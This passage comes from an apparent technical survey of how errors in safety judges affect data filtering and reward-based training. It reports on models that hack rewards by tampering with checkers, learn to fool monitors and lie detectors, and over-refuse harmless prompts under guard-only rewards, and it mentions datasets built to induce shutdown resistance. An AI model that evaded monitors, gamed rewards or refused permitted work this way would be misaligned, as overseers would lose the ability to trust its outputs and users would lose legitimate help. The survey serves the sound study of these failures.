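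The filter detected harmful examples better than the alternatives at every contamination ratio from 10% to 30%. Asking Llama-2 directly whether each example was harmful did worse than removing examples at random. But the filter's detection was still poor. At 30% contamination, its AUROC was 0.69, it caught 59% of the harmful examples, and 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless examples (α) and missed 41% of the harmful ones (β). Removing the flagged examples would leave contamination at about 18%.

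Even so, the model trained on this data gave harmful responses only 29.6% of the time, compared with 32.0% after removing every pair with a harmful label, which should have brought contamination to zero. Removing the same number of examples at random gave 37.5%, so having less data does not explain the result.

Choi and colleagues suggest that some pairs labeled harmless still make the model less safe, and that their filter removed some of these pairs. They may be right, but some of the labels could also be wrong, as in the safety datasets that Zhu and colleagues checked. The difference of 2.4 points is small, and Choi and colleagues give no spread for the run with perfect filtering.

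### What remains after four judges

Friedrich and colleagues tried to separate harm caused by misses from harm with other causes. They rebuilt the training set using only images that all four of their safety judges passed, then trained a model from scratch. Unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%.

In their results, the rate from unfiltered data was 20.6%. Removing what LlavaGuard flagged lowered it by about 4 points, and also removing what any of the other three judges flagged lowered it by another 3, to 13.6%.

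The 3 points are a rough estimate of the damage from LlavaGuard's misses. Of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, the stricter filter removed 14.7%, but a majority of the other judges flagged only 1.0%, so many of the removed images were probably harmless. When the researchers compared two smaller sets of equal size, the stricter filter lowered the rate by only 1.5 points, from 15.3% to 13.8%.

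Some of the remaining 13.6 points may come from training images that all four judges missed, or from safe outputs wrongly judged unsafe. But the researchers think they come mainly from the model combining harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. For example, a model that can draw a person, a knife and a red liquid can draw a stabbing without having been trained on pictures of one. Replacing the part of the system that processes the prompt with a version trained to avoid unsafe meanings also lowered unsafe outputs, from 16.6% to 9.6%, without any change to the training images.

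Later training can undo some of the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive images that all four judges had labeled entirely safe. In the model with 0% contamination, the share of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 percentage points, to 25.3%. This may be because the fine-tuning made the model better at drawing in general, including drawing unsafe things.

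### Tracing harm through gradients

A judge evaluates an item's content, so it can miss an item that seems harmless but changes the model for the worse. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for such items by calculating how each one would affect the model's weights. An item's gradient describes how the weights would change in one training step on it. If a harmless-looking item and an unsafe response have similar gradients, training on either should move the weights in roughly the same direction.

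The researchers calculated gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, and for 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset. To save time, they used a small model and only its last four blocks of layers. They compressed each layer's gradient into two short vectors, u and v, and measured the similarity of two examples as

s = Σ (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂),

where the sum runs over the layers. They then removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe responses and fine-tuned three models on the rest. For comparison, they had a language-model judge rate every example for safety and removed the worst 20%.

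The table gives the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | Trained on all data | Judge's worst 20% removed | Gradient method's 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient method reduced successful attacks in all three models and mostly preserved their other abilities, while the judge made almost no difference. Tulu 3 probably has too few overtly harmful examples to make up 20% of the dataset, so the judge must have removed mostly harmless ones. The comparison suggests that much of the data that weakens safety has no visible harm for a judge to find, but it therefore doesn't test how well a judge catches overt harm.

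Reddy and colleagues found that the removed examples more often contained failed Python runs, simple coding tasks or arithmetic word problems. Perhaps direct answers to direct requests teach a model to comply immediately. The researchers call these patterns suggestive and have not tested whether removing only those kinds of examples would help. They also judged the attacks with the HarmBench classifier, which did little better than guessing in the audit from *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

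Training on harmless data does not always weaken safety. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmful responses generally became more common in the first two rounds of training but less common later, and two 8-billion-parameter models ended with about the same rate of harmful responses as they started with. Some of the apparent harm was a judging error, because models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

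### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

A dataset can change a model's behaviour in ways that have no obvious connection to the dataset's subject. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, an effect discovered only after the model's release.

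To find more cases, the researchers searched for datasets that would produce a chosen behaviour, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. In one method, a language model wrote descriptions of possible datasets and generated about 150 examples from each. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on each set of examples and tested it for the behaviour. They kept the descriptions that worked best while still looking ordinary, had the language model revise them, and repeated the process. With this and three other methods, they collected 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, and many also produced the behaviours in larger models and other model families.

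In a test with 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers were right in 63% of trials when asked to identify a behaviour that the data would cause. Guessing would give 50%, and a frontier language model was right in 86%. Developers could therefore ask a model to read a sample of the dataset as a whole and predict its effects, in addition to judging each item. This would be harder in practice than in the test, because the model would have no list of behaviours to choose from.

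The collection proves that such datasets are possible, but Ye and colleagues found them by deliberate search, so it doesn't show how often ordinary data has side effects by accident.

### Traits that pass through clean text

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed it on models anyone can download in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or public figure and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. After removing malformed sequences, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

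In the most striking case, a Qwen student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. When a teacher was told to love pandas, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish its numbers from control numbers (AUROC 0.53), so a judge reading one sequence at a time would have almost no evidence to use. But Ministral students showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the control did.

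Stricter filtering for mentions of the trait may not help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) kept a text only if a GPT-4.1 judge put the chance of any reference to the animal below 1 in 100 million. That removes text about the animal, but the signal seems to lie elsewhere. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence that the signal depends on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly stops the transfer.

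*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains that the instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. The vector may not have this effect in a different model. When the researchers trained Qwen students on numbers from an OLMo teacher instructed to love cats, the students named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

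However, numbers may be unusually poor at carrying traits between different models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary language did carry a trait from one architecture to another.

The training method also affects whether a student model picks up its teacher's traits. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A LoRA update with a higher rank adds more weights. Before training, Qwen students named wolves in 9% of answers. After training with a teacher that favored wolves, they did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also nearly disappeared at rank 32, falling from 50% to 13%, when they removed the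 system prompt used in training.

Both groups tested preferences, not harmful behaviour, but the original study found that misalignment could also spread this way. The risk seems greatest when a developer uses LoRA to train a model on text written by another version of the same model.

### Three causes and how to tell them apart

A developer who finds leaked harm in a trained model can trace it to three kinds of item in the data, each of which needs a different remedy.

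| Cause | What a careful reader finds | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| A miss | A harmful item that the judge passed | A judge with a lower β on that kind of harm |
| A mixed response | Useful and harmful passages in the same item | Labels or training weights for separate passages |
| An item that is harmless by any label but harmful to train on | Nothing wrong with the item | Filtering by gradients, adding safe examples, or using a different model to write the data |

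To measure each cause, the developer could have people label the items the judge passed, passage by passage, and then retrain the model several times. Suppose the original model responds harmfully to 4% of test requests and the model trained on the filtered data to 12%. If removing the wholly harmful items lowers the rate to 8%, misses account for 4 percentage points. If also removing the harmful passages from mixed responses lowers it to 7%, those passages account for 1 more.

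The last 3 points come from training on data in which people find no harm. To see whether particular examples are responsible, the developer can remove those that a gradient method ranks highest and compare the result with removing the same number at random. If neither removal makes a difference, the damage may come from fine-tuning in general, and further filtering is unlikely to repair it.

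## Judges used as rewards or preference labels

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, training can change how often the judge is wrong. Random errors mostly slow training down, because the policy can't learn to trigger them. But if the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn, a judge that makes few errors at the start of training may make many by the end.

### Why random errors scale the signal by J

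Suppose a response gets a reward of 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if the judge flags it. With a false-alarm rate α of 5% and a miss rate β of 20%, a harmless response gets 0.95 on average and a harmful one gets 0.20. The difference is 0.75, which is 1 − α − β, or J, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. Let s be 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one. The expected reward is β + J × s, and the expected group mean is β + J × (mean of s), so

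expected reward − expected group mean = J × (s − mean of s).

A perfect judge would give s − mean of s, so random errors multiply the average push on each response by J. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact only before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which the errors also change. In a large group where a share p of responses is harmless and a share q = β + Jp passes, the full factor is

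J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))).

| Harmless share of the group, p | Signal compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.68 |
| 99% | 0.32 |

A judge's signal is weak when almost all responses are harmful or almost all are harmless. If nearly all are harmful, most of the responses that pass are misses, and if nearly all are harmless, most flags are false alarms. A judge that works well early in training can therefore be much less useful near the end, even if its error rates α and β stay the same.

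*Rate or Fate?* models the whole course of training as a kind of natural selection, in which types of response that earn more than the average reward become more common. In a simplified version, each training step multiplies a type's share by e^(η × expected reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. Each step therefore multiplies the odds of a harmful response by e^(−ηJ). With η = 0.01, cutting the harmful share from 10% to 1% takes about 240 steps with a perfect judge, 320 when J is 0.75 and 1,200 when J is 0.2. The harmful share stays the same if J is 0 and grows if J is negative. In this model, as long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast the policy improves but not the final result.

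J also appears when a judge labels preference pairs. If a pair has one harmless and one harmful response, and the judge's errors on the two are independent, the judge ranks them correctly with probability (1 − α)(1 − β) and reverses them with probability αβ. The difference between these probabilities is again J = 1 − α − β. With the rates above, the judge ranks 76% of pairs correctly, reverses 1%, and ties 23% by giving both responses the same verdict. If the developer drops the ties, only 1.3% of the remaining labels are wrong. But both responses pass in 19% of all pairs, and if a helpfulness score breaks those ties, it may favor the harmful response in many of them.

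### How far the rule holds

*Rate or Fate?* tested artificial random errors on programming tasks and found the predicted boundary at J = 0. However, the same value of J did not always give the same result. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, misses lowered the policy's score somewhat more than false alarms did. When training stopped, the policy scored 14.6 if most errors were misses and 16.0 if most were false alarms, compared with 20.8 without errors.

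Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the reward was reversed on 40% of mathematics questions, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning.

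Whether errors affect whole groups or individual rewards also matters. Plesner and colleagues trained policies to write code that had to pass unit tests. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of normal training, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

One likely reason is that equal rewards within a group cancel out. If all eight responses in a group are good, reversing every verdict leaves the rewards equal and does no damage. If the judge wrongly flags only one of them, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the policy learns a distinction that does not exist.

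Random errors can also make the final model less safe if the developer penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is a coefficient k times the KL divergence between the two. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of harm by e^(−J/k). With k = 0.5 and a starting harmful share of 10%, training ends at 1.5% with a perfect judge (J = 1) and at 3.9% with J = 0.5, however long it lasts. With a much smaller k, the difference almost disappears in theory, but a developer with a fixed training budget may stop before the gap closes.

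The oddest exception is that rewards containing no information can still improve some models. In one study covered by the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The Qwen model could reconstruct over half of the test questions from their opening words, so one explanation is that it had seen them before.

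Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematics, with some code, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. Safety tasks differ from these because a refusal counts as a safe response to almost any request, while no stock answer solves every mathematics problem.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to a reward and observed the effect on the policy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer. A wrong answer corresponds to a harmful response, so the researchers' "false positives" (wrong answers accepted as correct) are a safety judge's misses, and their "false negatives" (correct answers rejected) are its false alarms.

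With moderate random errors, training took longer but generally reached about the same accuracy. Systematic false alarms often had a similar effect. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the policy stopped using the mark and then learned normally. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected correct answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

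Systematic misses did more damage. In one test, the checker accepted wrong sums that were close to the right one. The miss rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response then earned the full reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau because accuracy improved but stopped below its normal level.

In two other tests, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies:

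| Word that guaranteed a reward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| "python" | 0.6% |

Both "Certainly" and "python" guaranteed a reward. The policy trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answers and otherwise worked through the sums as usual. The policy trained with "python" began writing code and making up the output, and answers produced this way were almost always wrong.

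How much accuracy fell depended largely on how much better responses with the word scored than other responses, and on how often the policy used the word before training. When a word earned the false reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The overall miss rate at the start predicted the drop poorly. One pattern of misses caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau.

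Occasional access to a perfect checker helped only to a limited extent. According to the survey, using one on every tenth step meant that training was delayed where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required using one on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the rewarded word.

In the natural-selection model, a miss can become dangerous when the judge passes one style of harmful response more often than it passes harmless responses. Suppose a judge passes 95% of harmless responses but always passes harmful responses in one particular style. For that style, J is 1 − 0.05 − 1 = −0.05, even if the judge's overall J is 0.75. Responses in that style therefore receive slightly more reward on average than harmless ones and should slowly replace them. The overall J can show no sign of this style if the style is rare when the developer measures the judge.

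Results from arithmetic tasks may overstate this danger for a reward based on safety alone. A real attempt at a hard arithmetic problem often receives no reward, so a model gains a lot from a trick that always fools the judge. A refusal almost always receives the full safety reward, so the model has little to gain from fooling a safety judge. The gain becomes large again when the developer also rewards helpfulness, because a harmful answer that the judge passes can then receive much more reward than a refusal.

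### Inheriting the habit from training data

Earlier fine-tuning can make a policy more likely to learn to exploit a judge, because learning the exploit depends on how often the policy already produces it when training against the judge starts. Exploiting a judge is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the developer intended.

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code, a test task in which a policy can earn the reward either by solving the problem or by tampering with the program that checks the answer. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Without the fine-tuning, two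 of eight models learned to hack, but their true performance levelled off.

The experiment suggests that contamination too small to worry a developer during fine-tuning can become serious once a reward amplifies it, but it included too few models to show that the fine-tuning made hacking more common. Khalifa and colleagues removed the inherited hacking by filtering the worked solutions with the true reward instead of the flawed one. A developer who uses the same judge for filtering and for rewards doesn't get this protection, because the judge will later reward the harmful examples it missed when filtering.

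### Simulated judges and real ones

The clearest comparison of random and systematic errors comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let programs pass without solving the problem. A judge read each response, and the model lost points for each one that the judge flagged as a hack. Here a miss is a hack that the judge does not flag, and a false alarm is an honest attempt that it does.

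The researchers used real judges, including a language model and a classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. They also simulated judges by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. They ran every version ten times.

Most runs with the real judges still ended in hacking. Simulated judges with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well or better, even when the real judge had been more accurate before training. The main language-model judge, Qwen3-235B, was 86% accurate on the researchers' test data, with a J of 0.64. The simulated 70% judge had a J of only 0.4, but its errors had no pattern for the policy to learn.

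Wong and colleagues explain the simulated results by comparing what hacking and honest work earn on average. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running at all, and a flag costs 3 points. With a judge that is 90% accurate:

- A hack earns 3.5 points and gets flagged 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.
- An honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time and gets flagged 10% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

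Honest work pays better, so the policy has a reason to keep solving problems. The same arithmetic gives a general condition. If honest attempts succeed with probability p and the penalty is w times the reward for passing the tests, honest work pays better when

w × J > 1 − p.

With p = 0.35 and w = 1, J must be above 0.65. A positive J is no longer enough, because the reward for passing the tests already favours hacking and the judge has to outweigh it. The 90% judge meets the condition with a J of 0.8, but the 70% judge does not.

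The condition suggests two ways to reduce hacking. One is to use easier problems, which raises p. Without a judge, every run on the hardest problem set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set. The other is to increase the penalty, which did suppress hacking more effectively. But when the penalty rose with the judge's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs degenerated into responses that made no real attempt at the problem, because the judge made up so much of the reward that avoiding flags mattered more than being right.

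Real judges broke the pattern because they became less accurate during training. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 43% after policies trained against it. On the same responses, accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges that were not used in those runs. Policies can learn to produce responses that a judge misgrades, and different judges can misgrade many of the same responses, so adding a second judge may help less than expected from its separate test results.

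Judges' accuracy before training also did not predict which would work best in training. GLM 5.1 started at 85% accuracy and Qwen3-235B at 86%, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3-235B. Letting the judges reason before answering improved Qwen3-235B's results and made GLM 5.1's worse.

Large differences in accuracy are still informative. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Testing judges on fixed responses can therefore rule out a poor one, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

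Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which means leaving flagged responses out of training instead of penalising them. Even with perfect labels, 4 of 10 runs ended in hacking. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it used the loophole successfully and did not also solve the problem, so failed attempts to use it stayed in the data, as did correct solutions that used it unnecessarily. The policy could still earn rewards for responses that used the loophole, and screening added no penalty for using it.

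A safety filter could have the same weakness. Suppose the model being trained says that a law against poisoning is pointless, then refuses to help poison someone. A developer whose policy prohibits only harmful instructions would correctly label that response harmless. Rewarding it might still strengthen a way of thinking that leads the model to give harmful instructions elsewhere.

Exploitation is not inevitable. In another task, a medical chat, the policy could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess about a diagnosis. A stronger judge, a stricter threshold and easier questions together cut such answers by 23 percentage points, to about the level reached without the loophole, without reducing medical accuracy. In a third task, writing short biographies, similar changes to the judge cut responses full of invented facts by 86 percentage points, whereas the original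 judge had made no difference.

Retraining the judge on its own mistakes can also help. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this lowered the average number of misses during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. This experiment and the one by Wong and colleagues both used small policies and weaknesses the researchers already knew about, whereas a developer usually has to find the weakness first.

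### A lie detector that labels preferences

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a judge that affects training only through the preference labels. Their dataset has 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful response and a response that contradicts the facts. They trained a simple classifier to recognise lies from a language model's internal activations. This classifier acts as the safety judge and lies are the harm, so its detection rate is 1 − β.

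The labels simulate human raters who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie scores 2 points, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the labels, either directly with DPO or by training a reward model and using it in GRPO.

If the detector caught lies at random with probability d, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d. Honesty would have a higher average reward whenever the detector caught more than a third of lies. But the policies trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their responses when the detection rate was below about 75%. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of responses were lies, and almost all of them scored below the detector's threshold. The policy had learned to write lies that the detector missed, so the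 average detection rate no longer applied to them.

With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the policy's responses were lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the labels then contain too few successful lies for the reward model to learn from.

The shift between the two outcomes is abrupt, and a small change in the false-alarm rate (α) can be enough to cause it. The detector caught about 68% of lies at an α of 0.1% and about 91% at an α of 1%. A developer who chose the stricter limit to reduce human review would have kept fewer than one in a hundred truthful responses out of review, and might have ended up with a dishonest model.

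The policies trained with DPO lied much less, in under 25% of responses at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, they lied 15% of the time. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so the policy cannot try new lies during training and find out which are rewarded. It seems to have learned roughly how often the labels favoured lying, without learning much about which lies the detector misses. The rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, which is closer to what the theory of random errors predicts.

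A strong KL penalty also kept the GRPO policies honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, lying fell towards zero as the penalty increased. When the penalty was weak, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. The penalty kept each policy close to the original model, which was mostly honest. It would help little if the original model already had the behavior the developer wanted to remove.

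Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong penalty, training on fixed responses where possible, and a separate detector, held out of training, to check for evasion. The exact thresholds come from one dataset, with a simple rule in place of human raters, so they may not apply elsewhere. The experiment also rewarded lying unusually strongly, since each undetected lie received twice the reward of a truthful response.

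### When refusing is the safest way to score

In the arithmetic experiments, a systematic false alarm was usually the milder error because the policy could learn another way to write a correct answer. In safety training, refusing may be the easiest way to avoid a false alarm.

An experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how far a policy can move towards refusal. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a guard model as the only source of reward. A response earned 1 if the guard rated both the response and the reasoning before it as safe, and 0 if it rated either one as controversial or unsafe. They also tried a hybrid reward based on a separate model's helpfulness score:

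- An unsafe response gets −10, or its helpfulness score if that is lower.
- A refusal gets −5, or its helpfulness score if that is lower.
- Any other response gets its helpfulness score.

All the training prompts were harmful, and many were written as jailbreaks. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The table gives the results without a separate reasoning stage.

| Reward | Refusals | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B |
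|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Guard only | 96.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

The Qwen Team does not report refusals of benign prompts separately. If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model trained with the guard-only reward refused about 2,135 of the 2,210 prompts. Only 2,000 of the prompts were harmful, so the model would have refused at least about 135 of the 210 benign ones, or 64%.

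For the hybrid reward, the same calculation leaves the refusal rate on benign prompts very uncertain. The model's 5.3% overall refusal rate corresponds to about 117 refusals. Anywhere from none to all of these could have been on benign prompts, so the model could have refused up to 56% of the benign prompts.

The lack of a reward for helpfulness could be enough to explain the rise in refusals, even without errors by the guard. A perfect guard would also give a refusal the full reward, and because training included no harmless prompts, the policy never lost reward by refusing.

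A rough calculation suggests that removing unsafe responses does not fully explain the rise in refusals. Before training, WildGuard rated 64.7% of responses safe, and 12.9% of responses were refusals. If training had only removed the unsafe responses and kept the mix of safe ones, refusals would have risen to about 20% (12.9 / 64.7), or 27% using the other judge's figures, but they rose to 96.6%. False alarms on safe answers that were not refusals would have pushed the policy towards refusing, especially since the guard-only reward counts "controversial" as unsafe. But the calculation treats all prompts as alike, and refusal may generalise more easily than careful answering.

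The hybrid reward doesn't show whether judge error was the main cause of the refusals, because it added a helpfulness score, penalised refusals and stopped penalising controversial responses at once. A cleaner experiment would train four policies, using either the guard's verdicts or correct human labels, each with and without a reward for helpfulness. If the policy trained on correct labels without the helpfulness reward refused almost as often as the one in the table, judge error would not be the main cause.

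The hybrid reward also changes how much each kind of judge error matters. Suppose a good answer and a harmful one would each get a helpfulness score of 2, and the guard always recognises a refusal. If the guard wrongly flags good answers on a topic with probability a, a good answer gets 2 when it isn't flagged and −10 when it is, so its average reward is 2(1 − a) − 10a = 2 − 12a. Refusing gets −5, so it has a higher average reward than answering only if a is above about 58%. With the guard-only reward, refusing has the higher average whenever a is above zero.

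The hybrid reward protects less against misses. If the guard misses a kind of harmful answer with probability b, that answer earns 2b − 10(1 − b) = 12b − 10 on average, which beats a refusal once b is above 42%. With the guard-only reward, it could never beat a refusal. This may partly explain why Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of the hybrid model's responses as unsafe, compared with 0.3% for the guard-only model. WildGuard rated only 1.9% of the hybrid model's responses as unsafe, so the size of the difference depends heavily on the judge.

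### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless requests

Another way to avoid blanket refusal is to train on both harmful and harmless requests and reward them differently. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, turned to this design after an earlier attempt failed. In that attempt, they used only harmful prompts and a safety reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about safety before answering. The reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

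In the final version, a response to a harmful prompt earns 1 if a moderation classifier's highest harm score is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. A response to a harmless prompt gets a helpfulness score instead. The reward for these responses does not use the moderation classifier, so its false alarms on good answers cannot affect the reward.

The developer can then adjust the balance by changing the mix of prompts. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer but also more likely to refuse. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and rewarding helpful responses to them, reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

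They also tried scoring responses to harmful prompts with the general reward model instead of the safety classifier. This gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusal but a narrower range of choices. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety seem useful mainly because they give the developer more control.

As with Beam's reward, much then depends on sorting the prompts correctly. If a harmful request ends up among the harmless ones, the policy gets a higher reward for a more useful harmful answer, and no safety judge checks the answer. Developers who use a judge to sort the prompts need to know its α and β on prompts, which can be quite different from its rates on responses.

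Using separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts also doesn't fully separate their effects, because both rewards update the same model. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used the same division and mixed the two kinds of prompt to prevent a collapse into refusal. On harmful prompts, they also rewarded the model for considering harmful possibilities in its reasoning, as long as the final answer was safe. At first, they applied one combined reward to the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning became far more harmful than they intended, and this spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately made training stable. A systematic error in the reward for harmful prompts could spread to harmless prompts in the same way, even though the judge never scores responses to them.

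## Correcting the training loss for known error rates

If a judge's errors are random and the developer knows α and β, changing the training loss can cancel the errors on average, without relabeling the data. Researchers developed these methods for classifiers and later adapted them to rewards and preference pairs. The algebra is exact when both conditions hold, but they seldom do for real judges.

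### Backward and forward correction

Suppose a developer trains a small guard model on a larger judge's labels. For each text, let ℓ_safe be the guard's loss if the right answer is "safe" and ℓ_harm its loss if the right answer is "harmful". Ordinary training uses whichever loss matches the judge's label. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed using a mixture of the two:

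loss on a passed text = [(1 − β) × ℓ_safe − α × ℓ_harm] / J

loss on a flagged text = [(1 − α) × ℓ_harm − β × ℓ_safe] / J.

With α = 5% and β = 20%, J is 0.75, so a passed text has a loss of 1.07 ℓ_safe − 0.07 ℓ_harm and a flagged text has a loss of 1.27 ℓ_harm − 0.27 ℓ_safe. The judge passes 95% of harmless texts and flags 5%. Weighting the two losses by these shares gives exactly ℓ_safe, the loss that a correct label would have given. The same calculation for harmful texts gives ℓ_harm.

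*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended this method to more than two classes and called it backward correction, because it multiplies the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix. The paper also studied forward correction, which changes the guard's prediction rather than the losses. If the guard gives a text a harm probability of h, the judge should flag it with probability α + Jh, and training compares that probability with the judge's label. For h = 0.9, the predicted flag rate is 72.5%. If the judge passes the text, the guard's loss is −ln(0.275) = 1.29, compared with 2.30 without the correction. The loss is smaller because the correction accounts for the judge missing a fifth of harmful texts.

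Backward correction has the stronger guarantee. For any model, it makes the average loss equal to what it would be with correct labels. Forward correction guarantees only that the best possible model is the same as with correct labels, provided the network is flexible enough to represent it, but it did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and film reviews.

One likely reason is that the backward loss can be negative, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) also notes. If the guard gives a passed text a 90% probability of being safe, the corrected loss is 1.07 × 0.105 − 0.07 × 2.303 = −0.04. As that probability approaches 100%, the loss falls without limit, so a network that can memorise its labels can keep lowering the loss without becoming more accurate. The forward loss on a passed text never falls below −ln(0.95) = 0.05.

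Natarajan and colleagues also describe a simpler remedy, changing the classifier's cutoff. The judge in the example flags 42.5% of texts that are equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A guard trained to predict the judge's flags should therefore call a text harmful when the predicted probability of a flag exceeds 42.5%, rather than 50%.

All of these methods need the error rates, a requirement that *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls a bottleneck in practice. Patrini and colleagues estimate the rates without correct labels by finding items that almost certainly belong to a class. For a safety judge, that would mean measuring how often it flags the most blatantly harmful texts. But a judge probably misses fewer of those than of other harmful texts, so the estimate of β would be too low. Using a labeled random sample avoids this problem.

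The correction can also allow for systematic errors. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) generalises it to error rates that vary by item. Nobody knows those rates for every text, but in practice one can measure α and β separately for each topic or style.

### Corrected rewards

For a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, backward correction simplifies to

corrected reward = (reward − β) / J.

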